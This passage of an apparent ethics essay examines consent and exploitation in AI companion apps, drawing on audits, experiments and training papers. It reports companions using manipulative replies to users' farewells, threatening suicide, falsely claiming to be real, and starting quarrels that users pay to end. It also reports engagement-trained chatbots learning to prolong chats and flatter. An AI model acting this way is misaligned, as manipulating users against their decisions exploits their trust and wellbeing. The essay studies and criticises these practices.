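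The answer will probably differ between users of the same product. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. A widower who can't leave his flat may gain from a companion for years. But a student who stays in with the same companion during her first term may miss the weeks when other students are making friends.

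## Is consent valid under emotional pressure?

Even a user who gains from her companion overall may have paid for parts of it only because the character pleaded with her. Ferguson's defence of unfair deals wouldn't apply to those payments if the pleading made her consent invalid.

### Four ways consent might fail

Ferguson examines four things that might invalidate consent: fraud, pressure, coercion and unfairness.

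Fraud invalidates consent if the buyer would have refused had she known the truth. Most users know that their companion is software, but some apps make this unclear. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky resembles a human dating app, and that many apparent humans messaged their test account. If a user paid to answer one of these messages because she wrongly thought a person had written it, her consent would be invalid.

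Pressure invalidates consent only when it interferes with someone's thinking, as it might if a university demanded an instant answer to a job offer. A graduate with a few weeks to choose between two good jobs is under pressure too, but her consent is valid. Sellers with bad terms to hide have a reason to rush people.

Coercion requires an impermissible threat, so a company doesn't coerce a user by keeping a voice message locked until she pays, however much she wants to hear it.

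Ferguson denies that unfairness invalidates consent. Lies, threats and strong pressure interfere with a person's decision, but a bad price doesn't. So an overpriced virtual coat doesn't by itself show that the buyer's consent was defective. But if hardly anyone would pay that price in a calm moment, we should ask what else influenced her.

Ferguson concludes that consent is valid when people understand the terms, have space to think, and haven't agreed because of an impermissible threat. Consent given under emotional pressure can pass this test. A user may know that a coat costs 10 dollars, have all evening to decide and face no threat, yet buy it because her companion seems so disappointed. The disappointment leads her to ask whether she can bear to upset the character, rather than whether the coat is worth 10 dollars to her. It seems reasonable to count this as interference with her decision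 too.

Charities also appeal to our feelings, and we don't usually think this invalidates donors' consent. Their appeals differ from the character's because the hungry child in a charity's photograph exists, and the donation helps to feed him. If the character feels nothing, buying the coat relieves no disappointment, so the user has a reason to buy it only if she likes the coat or enjoys the story.

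Consent may also be partly valid. In Ferguson's example, someone threatens to flick your ear unless you give him a bite of your sandwich. He has no right to flick your ear, but the threat is so minor that your consent still seems partly valid. One response is that an act can be more or less permissible, depending on how valid the consent is. Ferguson finds that hard to accept and prefers a threshold, above which consent has its full effect and below which it has none.

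Ferguson doesn't say where the threshold lies. It seems sensible to set it higher when more is at stake, just as doctors take more care over consent to surgery than to a blood test. Slightly weakened consent might then be enough for a 3-dollar voice message but not for a year's subscription. But someone who gives in to mild pressure and buys a 3-dollar message every evening spends about 90 dollars a month, so a company should look at the pattern as well as at each sale.

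### Agreeing to the app and agreeing to each purchase

Suppose the subscriber was calm when she read the price and agreed to pay 20 dollars a month. That agreement covers the conversations, but a gift she later buys because the character begged for it needs separate consent.

Some users ask for a jealous or possessive character, and in doing so they agree in advance to its begging and clinging, much as people who pay to enter a haunted house agree to be frightened. But agreeing to emotional pressure is different from agreeing to buy things while under it. Visitors to a haunted house would have a fair complaint if an actor blocked the exit and offered them a 50-dollar photograph.

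Extra time is harder to judge than an extra purchase, because the user signs nothing and can close the app whenever she likes. An ad-funded company still earns money from that time. If she says goodbye and then stays another half hour, the company may say she must have wanted to. Whether that is right depends on why people stay.

### How companions respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, which is useful to a company that earns money when she stays.

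The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 chats on each app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They classified the replies by hand. PolyBuzz's characters gave a manipulative reply to 59% of farewells, Talkie's to 57%, Replika's to 31%, Character.AI's to 26.5% and Chai's to 13.5%. These five apps averaged 37.4%.

The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose. Flourish was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to tell whether this was because of its mission or because it had no extras to sell.

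The replies used six tactics, and the researchers tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, then said goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of the tactics, and participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

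| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Suggests it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt or to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
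| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people talking. The most effective was a hint, in which the companion said that it wanted "to say one more thing" before the user left. It increased the number of further messages about fourteenfold, partly because people who received an ordinary farewell sent almost none. The hint gained about three messages and less than a minute and a half per user. That is trivial for one person, but it would add up to a lot of time for an app with millions of users.

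### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked how participants felt just after the companion's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they carried on, but curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic but none of the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick reply and left.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and 15% objected. When one companion described grabbing a person by the arm, the person offered to come back after eight that evening. So staying a little longer is poor evidence that someone has changed their mind, because often they are trying to leave without being rude.

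In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Average enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 with or without the hint, while curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 with it. This is strong evidence against the defence that people stay longer because the product has become more enjoyable.

The tactics carry different risks for companies. Claims of hurt and descriptions of restraint made people much more eager to quit, more likely to warn others and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, that companies should consider dropping such tactics, or at least using only some of them. A company that cared only about revenue would drop the crude tactics and keep the hint.

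De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. In the experiments, however, participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, although it didn't put them off the app. Noticing may still help, because a later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity had less effect on people who suspected a manipulative motive.

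Participants in the experiments had only just met the companion, so the results may not apply to someone who has talked to hers for a year. Nobody had to pay anything either, so the experiments show that these tactics get people to stay longer, but not that they get them to spend money. The audit also doesn't show who is responsible for each reply. The company might have asked for it, the model might have learned it in training, or, on apps with user-made characters, another user might have written a clingy personality.

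### Companions that seem to need care

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* provides evidence about longer relationships from interviews with 16 young adults who had been romantically involved with an AI. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. Another tried to end her relationship with a possessive character, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person but was frightened anyway, and the experience put her off trying another AI relationship.

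A third participant said her AI boyfriend would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. This used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. We don't know whether the company planned these quarrels, but it earned money from them. She was a little like a taxi passenger who agrees to pay by the mile and is then charged for a detour the driver added. She had agreed to pay for messages, but that hardly means she agreed to pay to end fights that the company's own product started.

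Some companions also insisted that they were real, and one told a participant that its existence was "simply the truth". Another participant, whose companion had promised to find her if he ever entered the real world, concluded that he probably did love her. If she bought him gifts because she believed this, something close to fraud would undermine her consent, even if the terms of service said the character was artificial.

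We can't tell from sixteen people how common any of this is. Some had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which chats to share. Not every payment involved pressure. One man thought the 40 dollars he paid was worth it because his companion seemed to understand what it was like to be autistic in an unsympathetic family.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas offers an explanation of why simulated distress might work. People want comfort when they are upset and want to give it when someone else is. A companion that seems distressed appeals to both wishes, so a user who leaves it gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs her. This might make it harder for her to refuse a gift for the character than an upgrade for herself, since refusing the gift feels selfish.

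The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In the farewell experiment, guilt explained none of the effect, and claims of hurt were the least effective of the five tactics. People may not feel responsible for a character after only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are more attached. Researchers could test this by showing the same appeal to new and long-standing users.

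### Three ways to sell the same upgrade

Suppose a company sells extra memory for 5 dollars a month, and the feature is worth about that to most users.

In one version, the offer appears on a settings page that lists the price, what the companion will remember and how to cancel. A user who buys it may be lonely and very attached to her companion, but her consent is still valid because she can compare what she would get with what she would pay.

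Another version uses emotional upselling. The character tells her that it hurts to keep forgetting her birthday, and that 5 dollars would fix this. The message is partly informative, since the character really will remember more if she pays, but the hurt is there to make refusing unpleasant. A company could measure how much the hurt increases sales. If 40 of every 1,000 users buy from the settings page, and 90 of a similar 1,000 buy after the character's appeal, the appeal is responsible for about 50 of those 90 sales. Some of those buyers might have overlooked the settings page, so the company should also test a neutral reminder. If only 45 of another similar 1,000 buy after the reminder, most of the other 45 buyers bought because of the character's apparent pain.

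In the last version, a blurred message appears in the chat, with a line saying that the character wrote it for her. If she pays, she can read it and everything else the character remembers about her. This works mainly through curiosity, as the hint does in the farewell experiments. Buying something unseen can be fully voluntary, as when people buy sealed packs of football cards and enjoy the surprise. But they know roughly what is in the pack, while the user doesn't know whether the blur hides a moving letter or two bland sentences. The company's model might even write the message only after she pays, in which case the blur hides nothing and the claim that the character has already written to her is false.

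The company could fix most of this by telling users what kind of message is blurred, how long it is and whether it exists yet. It should also avoid showing blurred messages when users say goodbye. A user who has just said she is going to bed has already decided what to do next, and showing her a blurred message is an attempt to make her reconsider.

### Whether it matters that users know it is fiction

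A defender could reply that all this takes the character's feelings too seriously, because the user knows they are made up. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe. It draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who thought that readers treat a novel much as children treat a cup they pretend is a stethoscope. We can feel afraid during a horror film without believing that anything is in the room. One woman with an AI boyfriend compared the relationship to reading romance books, which people enjoy knowing the stories aren't true.

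If this is right, a user who buys her companion a coat is no more deluded than a parent who buys clothes for a doll. She is paying to continue a story she likes, and its sad parts may be among the best. This seems a fair description of many users, and it is kinder than assuming that anyone who loves a chatbot is confused.

But Voinea and colleagues also think companies weaken the boundary between the story and real life. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and a last page, a companion writes to the user at any hour, in what looks like an ordinary messaging app. They call this "leaky" fiction and think the leaks probably reflect commercial incentives.

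Serial novelists also had commercial incentives, and their readers paid to find out what happened next. A cliffhanger makes readers want more of the story, and the next instalment gives it to them. The characters don't address each reader by name, ask for money and weep until they get it. A companion character that is hurt by a refusal to pay makes the user want to stop its distress, which the company's product has just produced and directed at her.

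The fiction argument therefore answers the charge of fraud well but the charge of pressure poorly. People jump at the loud parts of a film even when they know it is made up. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond. If so, a reminder that the character is artificial will do little for someone who feels guilty about leaving it.

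Companions don't always have to be cheerful. A user who enjoys drama could have a character that sulks, envies and pines for her. The character can want things in the story, such as a castle in Spain, but it shouldn't want anything the company sells, because the company would then be using the story to ask her for real money.

### What therapists may ask of their patients

Wertheimer discussed sex between psychotherapists and their patients as a possible case of exploitation. The case is a useful comparison for companion AI because the patient has already agreed to treatment, and the therapist then proposes something new within a relationship that depends on trust.

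Courtois, in *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists*, argues that patients can't consent to sex with their therapists, because therapists have so much more power, status and knowledge. Another common explanation is transference, roughly a patient's tendency to direct feelings from earlier relationships at the therapist. This explanation is weak. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* points out that many practitioners don't use the concept or don't believe in it, and that transference, if it exists, often occurs outside therapy too. If it always invalidated consent, it would also invalidate consent in many ordinary romantic relationships.

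A better argument for barring therapists from even asking for consent works whether or not some patients could validly give it. A therapist is badly placed to judge whether a patient's consent is valid, because he wants it to be. Patients also need to know that he won't use what they confide to get something else from them. The rule protects all patients, including those who could have decided well for themselves.

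The comparison with companion apps is limited because sex with a therapist is far more serious than buying a virtual coat, and therapists have professional duties that companies lack. We can't conclude that a user's consent is invalid whenever a companion suggests a purchase. But a company can't tell which users are buying freely, and it earns more if it assumes they all are. Users could also confide more safely if they knew that a sales pitch would never follow.

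Therapists can still change their terms, for example by raising their fees, if they give notice and don't announce the change while a patient is in tears. A companion company can do the same by writing to users in its own name. It would be different if the character asked a user to accept a higher price so that the two of them could stay together. The user would then be responding to someone she loves, even though the request came from a company she might have refused.

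*This Couldn't Happen to Me* distinguishes boundary violations from crossings, which depart from the usual rules without doing harm, such as giving a patient the taxi fare home in a snowstorm. Sending a user a free voice message on a terrible night is similar to giving the taxi fare, but charging the user 3 dollars to unlock the same message uses their trust to make a sale.

### Which practices leave consent intact

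For a typical adult who knows that her companion is software, the evidence and arguments support roughly these judgements:

| Practice | Effect on consent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly labelled subscription or upgrade | intact | she can compare the product with its price |
| Gifts on a separate shop page | intact | she decides when to look and can leave without a scene |
| A clingy character she asked for, with nothing on sale in the chat | intact | she chose the drama and pays nothing to end it |
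| A blurred message with no description | weakened | she can't judge what she is buying |
| A hint at a secret just after she says goodbye | weakened | it works through curiosity against a decision she has made |
| A character that seems hurt if she doesn't buy | weakened, or defeated if it keeps pleading after she refuses | she is deciding whether to cause pain, not whether she wants the product |
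| Paid messages to end a quarrel the character started | usually defeated | the product created the trouble that she pays to end |
| A sale that depends on her believing that the character is a real person | defeated | she would have refused had she known the truth |

The judgements about weakened consent are the least certain. A confident user who finds a character's pleading funny may consent fully, while someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may not. Since a company can't easily tell these users apart, it could offer refunds for a day on anything bought in a chat. If many users asked for refunds after pleas but few did after buying from the shop page, that would be good evidence that the pleas were getting people to buy things they didn't want.

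Weakened consent also makes the price more important. If a user buys a coat at a fair price because a character pleads with her, she can complain only about the plea. She can also complain about the price if the coat is badly overpriced and her consent falls below Ferguson's threshold.

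## Does it matter who made the user dependent?

Imagine two companion companies that both charge 20 dollars a month. One sells a companion to a widower who already talks to nobody. The other signs up a man with a fairly busy life. A year later he talks to hardly anyone except his companion, partly because the company tuned it to keep him coming back. Each man would now pay 200 dollars a month to keep his companion. Most people would think much worse of the second company, though the two would be alike if only a user's present position and the terms mattered.

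### Vulnerability and past injustice

The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, someone exploits you if he gains more from a deal, and you gain less, than each of you would have without that injustice. An employer who pays a worker 2 dollars an hour exploits her if he or anyone else has unjustly cut her off from other work. If she earns 2 dollars only because few people want her skills, the wage isn't exploitative, even if the employer could afford to pay much more.

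Nobody wronged the widower, so on Steiner's view a company wouldn't exploit him even by charging 200 dollars. The second company would exploit its user at that price only if it had treated him unjustly while he was becoming attached, for instance by deceiving him. Merely making a very pleasant product wouldn't count as treating him unjustly.

The verdict on the widower is hard to accept. Goodin thinks we must protect vulnerable people whatever the source of their vulnerability, and several other philosophers agree that exploitation needs no earlier injustice. In Zwolinski's example, poor planning leaves a traveller stranded in the desert, and a rescuer demands everything she owns. That seems exploitative although nobody wronged her beforehand. Steiner's defenders could reply that refusing easy help to someone in danger is itself unjust, but that reply doesn't apply to the widower, since nobody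 owes him a companion.

Goodin seems right that a company can exploit a need it didn't create, but who created the need can still matter. A garage that overcharges a stranded motorist exploits him even if it didn't cause the breakdown. If the garage also scattered the nails that burst his tyres, it wronged him before he arrived, and charging a fair price for the repair wouldn't undo that wrong. A company that designs its companion AI to make users dependent can wrong them in the same way, even when the subscription is cheap.

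### Needs that people bring on themselves

The moral hazard objection also applies to Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable. If you must offer me good terms whenever I'm in trouble, I can take risks partly at your expense, so your duty not to exploit me would let me take advantage of you. We could avoid this by excluding vulnerabilities that people are responsible for. A user who dropped her friends to spend every evening with an AI character then couldn't demand a lower price because she needed the character.

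Ferguson describes an extreme case of self-inflicted need. A man seals and fences off a pit and posts clear warnings about what he charges for rescue. A woman climbs the fence, prises off the cover and jumps in. If people must bear the full cost of their free choices, it could be fair to charge her a million euros. Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, offers a way to avoid this conclusion by separating whether someone is responsible for her situation from how much that situation may fairly cost her. On this view, the woman can be entirely to blame for being in the pit and still not owe a million euros.

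A company that trains its product to hold people's attention isn't much like the man with the fence, because it invites people in and its product becomes harder to leave as they use it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as mental health support, argues that attachment is a predictable result of designing for warmth and continued use. It also argues that companies that call dependency "user misuse" are protecting themselves legally rather than meeting an ethical obligation.

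The moral hazard objection can also count against the company. If the company is allowed to charge attached users whatever they will pay, it profits from making them more attached, while they bear the consequences. It also controls much of the risk, since it can change the character for everyone overnight.

The user still has some control, and it's hard to tell how much of anyone's reliance comes from the product. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at first used it more for companionship about a year later. The app might have drawn them in, or they might have sought companionship anyway. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI increased reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, by 2.7 points out of 100. Discussing emotional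 topics instead of politics increased it by 8.6 points, so the topic mattered more than the AI's manner, but a companion app encourages both.

### How training can produce dependence

A company can make its users more dependent without anyone writing that aim into the product. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, trained its chatbot to be more engaging. The method had four steps:

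1. Log conversations. The team collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards.
2. Score the replies. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would score 1 and the last two would score 0.
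3. Train a reward model. This was a separate, smaller language model that learned to predict the score from the reply and the conversation before it.
4. Favour high-scoring replies. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

In tests on live users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. The team also ran a 30-day test of three ways to score replies, comparing each with a chatbot that had no reward model:

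| A reply scored well if the user | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| didn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Scoring by length alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest increase in return visits. Avoiding replies that people disliked increased return visits about twice as much. This partly supports the companies' usual defence that users return because they like the product.

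A reward model trained on engagement will give higher scores to replies that users tend to answer, whether or not those replies are good for them. Suppose a user writes that she should go to bed. The companion could say good night, or it could hint that it has something to tell her. Hints like this kept people talking in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. If the company's logs show the same pattern, the reward model will score the hint higher. The software can therefore learn to keep her up without anyone at the company deciding that it should, and without having a concept of dependence.

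Romantic replies could become more common in a product in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from a group that included some very heavy users. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. People may simply be more romantic when they have more time to talk, but a reward model trained only on such logs might favour romantic replies whether or not they prolong conversations.

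Training a product for engagement may not always lead it to pressure users to stay. When De Freitas and colleagues audited how apps reply to users saying goodbye, Chai gave fewer manipulative replies than most of the others. However, the audit came two years after the Chai paper, and the company may have changed its methods by then.

### What companies do now

The most detailed account of recent practice comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model and states that the goal was to increase engagement. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each new version for a week, typically on 10% of users, against a similar group with the old one. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how widely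 people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

Meta relied less than Chai on users' behaviour. Its main training signal came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Another model predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, but Meta used those predictions only to help select training examples. Meta had found that signals from users were easy to misread. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so rewarding thumbs-ups would have taught the model to flatter. Meta optimised version 12 too heavily for high reward scores, and people used it 2.9% less than the version before.

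A company that wants engagement therefore has reason to avoid the crudest methods, but only to protect engagement, not users. The main quality measures that Nie and colleagues list include needless refusals, emojis and a preachy tone, but not loneliness, reliance or regret. A week is also too short to reveal much dependence, because attachment can keep growing after that. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such an AI in the long run.

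Training can also shift a product towards romance by accident. Meta's team considered training its model on the prompts whose replies got the lowest average scores, which it assumed were the hardest. Long conversations tended to score low whatever their quality, so this rule would have given romantic and other roleplay four times its normal share of the training prompts. The team noticed and chose a different rule. A less careful company could have shipped a more romantic character without anyone asking for one.

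Replika and Character.AI have published much less about their training. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses a method that could help outsiders check on them. It takes real conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1 and infers the rewards that would best explain the chatbots' replies. The method can't prove what a company intended. A chatbot may sound devoted because it learned from romantic fiction, and Chai deliberately trained its model on novels because ordinary dialogue made the model dull.

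### How attachment becomes dependence on a company

A user who is attached to a character depends on the company that runs it only if she can't keep the character without that company. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, describes how this happens. Users experience forgotten details, model changes and outages as disruptions to a relationship, and only the company can fix them. If a user has to subscribe to get the memory or model she is used to, her emotional attachment has also made her economically dependent.

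The study used software to select posts that teenagers had probably written, but it didn't verify anyone's age. It also searched for discussions of overreliance, so it can't show how common the problem is, especially among adults. But nothing about becoming dependent in this way requires being young. Some of the causes also needn't be designed to create attachment. A company might limit the chatbot's memory for free users just to save money, and only later notice that its most attached users are the ones who pay to remove the limit.

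### Adding insult to injury

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Bhargava and Velasquez argue that social media companies wrong the people they addict. Addiction takes time from sleep, work and friends, and the companies could provide most of the benefits of social media without the addictive features.

Bhargava and Velasquez think the way social media platforms addict users adds insult to this injury. Unlike a cigarette, a platform learns what keeps each user watching and adapts to it, so the user supplies the data that deepen her own addiction. They consider this a worse insult than paternalism. Paternalists may think people are poor judges of their own good, but they at least care about it, whereas these companies act as if users' interests don't matter.

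Finally, they argue that this is exploitation in Wood's sense, because the companies profit from cravings they helped to create. Users also find it hard to escape, since few people can live or work without the internet and its constant reminders.

The point about data applies even more strongly to companion apps. Social media companies have to infer what holds someone's attention, while a companion's user may tell it what she fears and whom she misses. But Bhargava and Velasquez limit their discussion to harmful exploitation, which they call the easier case, and set aside the "hard case" in which both sides gain. So it isn't obvious that their argument applies to a contented subscriber.

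The complaint about harm, as it stands, doesn't apply to a user who would miss her companion but sleeps well and sees her friends. She may not even be addicted. One definition of addiction has six signs, including conflict with the rest of one's life and relapse after trying to stop, and she doesn't show those two.

But a company can harm a user by changing a product that still benefits her overall. Suppose an ad-funded companion is worth 30 dollars a month to her. The company then uses her chats to make the character harder to leave, and she starts staying up later than she means to, which costs her 10 dollars a month in lost sleep. She is still 20 dollars a month better off than with no app, but the company has made her 10 dollars a month worse off than before in order to show her more ads. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that the benefits don't require the addictive features, so she didn't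 need to bear that loss to get them.

The charge that this insults the user is only partly right. Learning from a customer isn't demeaning in itself; good barbers do it. It becomes demeaning when the company uses what she has confided to make stopping harder, without caring whether that is good for her. Any benefit to her is then a matter of luck. A company that checked whether each change left users better off, and dropped the changes that didn't, would not be treating her interests as irrelevant.

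The complaint about craving also applies to companion apps. The point about the internet mostly doesn't, because employers and universities expect people to be online, but hardly anyone needs a companion app for daily life.

### What the company believed, or should have

Bhargava and Velasquez don't claim that social media companies meant to addict anyone. In *Are we all exploiters?*, Ferguson explains why intent may not matter. On Ferguson's account, someone exploits you if he gains unfairly from you and either believes that his gain wrongs you or is to blame for not realising it.

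Ferguson arrives at this condition by rejecting stricter ones. A retailer opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons and foresees that he will be able to underpay the staff. Underpaying them isn't his aim, but we still blame him, so exploitation doesn't require intent. It doesn't require knowledge either. Another seller believes that prices ending in odd numbers are unfair on Tuesdays, and on a Tuesday he sells an apple for 151 dollars. His reason is too silly for his belief to count as knowledge, but he is right that the price is unfair and charges it anyway. Nor must exploiters believe that they are doing wrong. Some slaveholders may have sincerely believed that they wronged nobody, but they ought to have known better.

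Like the retailer, a company that wants growth and foresees dependence can't excuse an unfair gain by saying that it didn't intend to make anyone dependent. But Ferguson's account still requires the gain to be unfair, so a company that knowingly made a man dependent and kept charging him a fair price wouldn't be exploiting him, although, like the garage with the nails, it might have wronged him in another way.

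What a company should have realised depends partly on what it could easily have found out. When Meta compared two training methods, it detected a difference in engagement of about 1.5%. A company that can measure engagement this precisely can also ask a random sample of users whether they use the app more than they want to. It could repeat the survey for several months after each change and compare the answers with those of users who kept the old version. It could also check how much of its income comes from users who say yes, and whether long-standing users pay more than new ones for the same things.

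If these tests show that a new model's extra income comes mainly from people who are trying to cut down, and the company releases it anyway, it will be hard to believe that nobody there thought this income wronged those people. If the company never ran the tests, it may be negligent. Ferguson points out that people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant are usually to blame for their ignorance. But if the company looked carefully and found nothing, it hasn't exploited anyone on this account, even if its terms later prove to be unfair, though its users could still ask for better ones.

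Large companies may also divide the relevant knowledge between teams. The engineers know which replies keep people talking, the sales team knows who spends the most, and perhaps no single employee believes that the company is wronging anyone. We should ask what the company would have realised if the two teams had shared what they knew, because otherwise it could avoid blame just by keeping them apart. It is reasonable to expect less of a small developer, but even a small developer can tell what an automatic "I miss you" email is for without running a trial.

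### Published rules about reliance

Two leading AI developers have published rules on reliance for their general-purpose models. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has told them to support people's connections to the wider world and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

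Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both count against hinting at a secret when someone is going to bed, but they might differ over the contented subscriber. Under Anthropic's test, her reliance is acceptable if she would approve of it after thinking it over, which respects her judgement. But a product that has shaped her wishes for a year may also have shaped what she approves of. OpenAI's rule gives more weight to her life outside the chat, which is harder for a product to distort. But the rule could lead a model to nudge her towards people she has good reason to avoid.

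These rules mainly cover how a model treats people in conversation, not what a companion company charges or how it measures success. A company could therefore adopt either set and still raise prices for its most attached users. But a company that has published a rule against fostering reliance can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the danger.

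## When the law may interfere, and what current rules reach

A company that overcharges an attached user may wrong her, but whether the state should stop it is a separate question. Wertheimer distinguished a wrong's moral weight, meaning how serious it is, from its moral force, meaning the reasons it gives other people to intervene. The two can differ a lot. Lying to a spouse about an affair is a serious wrong that few countries punish, while parking across a neighbour's driveway is a minor one that can easily lead to a fine.

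They are especially likely to differ in mutually advantageous exploitation, because the simplest way to stop an unfair deal is to stop the deal altogether, which also ends the user's gains from it.

### What a ban would cost users

Suppose a regulator closes the subscriber's app because its price is too high. She stops overpaying by 8 dollars a month, but she also loses the 30 dollars a month she was gaining. Someone with nobody else to talk to at night might lose much more. Wertheimer thought this was a strong reason not to prohibit deals that both sides want.

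A price cap is less drastic but carries some of the same risk. Suppose developers charge 20 dollars a month, serving each subscriber costs 5, and the law caps the price at 12. A developer with 2,000 subscribers would have 14,000 dollars a month left for its other costs. If those costs were 10,000 dollars, it would stay open, and every subscriber would save 8 dollars a month. A developer with the same other costs but only 1,000 subscribers would have 7,000 dollars left and would close, although it was making a profit at 20 dollars. Its users would lose everything they had been gaining from the app. The regulator would need to know the costs of hundreds of apps to set a safe cap.

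Rules about particular practices are safer. A company banned from selling voice messages to people in distress loses only those sales.

### Grounds for interfering anyway

Some users pay too much because they don't know about better terms. If the subscriber has never heard of the rival that charges 8 dollars, a rule that makes prices easy to compare helps her. It also avoids the objection that the law is being paternalistic, since she remains free to pay 20 dollars.

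Wertheimer also saw a strategic reason to interfere when the seller has market power. If the law forbade anyone to charge a stranded hiker more than 5 dollars for water, the seller in the desert would probably still sell, because 5 dollars is worth more to the seller than the bottle. The hiker can't get this price by bargaining, because the seller knows she won't walk away.

An attached user is in a similar position. The company that raised her price from 20 to 60 dollars spends 4 dollars a month to serve her, so it would still make 16 dollars a month at the old price. If the law forbade it to charge existing users more than newcomers, it would have little reason to drop her, and she would get better terms than she could win alone. This argument fails when the seller would rather leave the market than accept the rule, so it is a stronger case for equal prices for old and new users than for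 a low price cap for everyone.

Competition can be another reason for the law to interfere. A company that stops its characters from hinting at secrets when users say goodbye may lose advertising income to rivals that carry on. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

Governments can also reduce users' vulnerability by paying for befriending services or making it easier to move a companion to another provider. Someone with alternatives needs less protection from any one seller. This is the best answer to people who think the wrong lies in profiting from unmet need, because it addresses the need. But a new community centre takes years to build, and it may not do much for someone who already dreads losing a particular character.

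### Noxious markets

These arguments concern deals between one company and one user, but a whole market can also be judged. In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, the philosophers Clinton Castro and Adam Pham assess the market in which people exchange their attention for media. They use two criteria: whether the market tends to produce extremely harmful outcomes for individuals or society, and whether it reflects or depends on weakened agency. Agency is weakened, roughly, when people are less able than usual to understand or control what they are agreeing to. Castro and Pham think both criteria give cause for concern about services such as Facebook and YouTube, and that governments should regulate these services like other harmful, addictive products.

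Ad-funded companions like Talkie belong to this market. The harm criterion is hard to apply to companions, because the trials so far have found small average effects on adults and haven't followed the heaviest users. The case based on agency is stronger, since De Freitas and colleagues showed that a hint can keep people talking after they decide to leave.

A noxious market can justify rules that also apply to people it doesn't hurt. Moderate drinkers pay alcohol duty and put up with licensing hours because of the harm alcohol does to others. The contented subscriber could also have to accept a slower checkout or a character that never mentions money. She would have a stronger objection to losing the app, since there is little evidence of extreme harm to adults like her.

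### Rules that depend on harm

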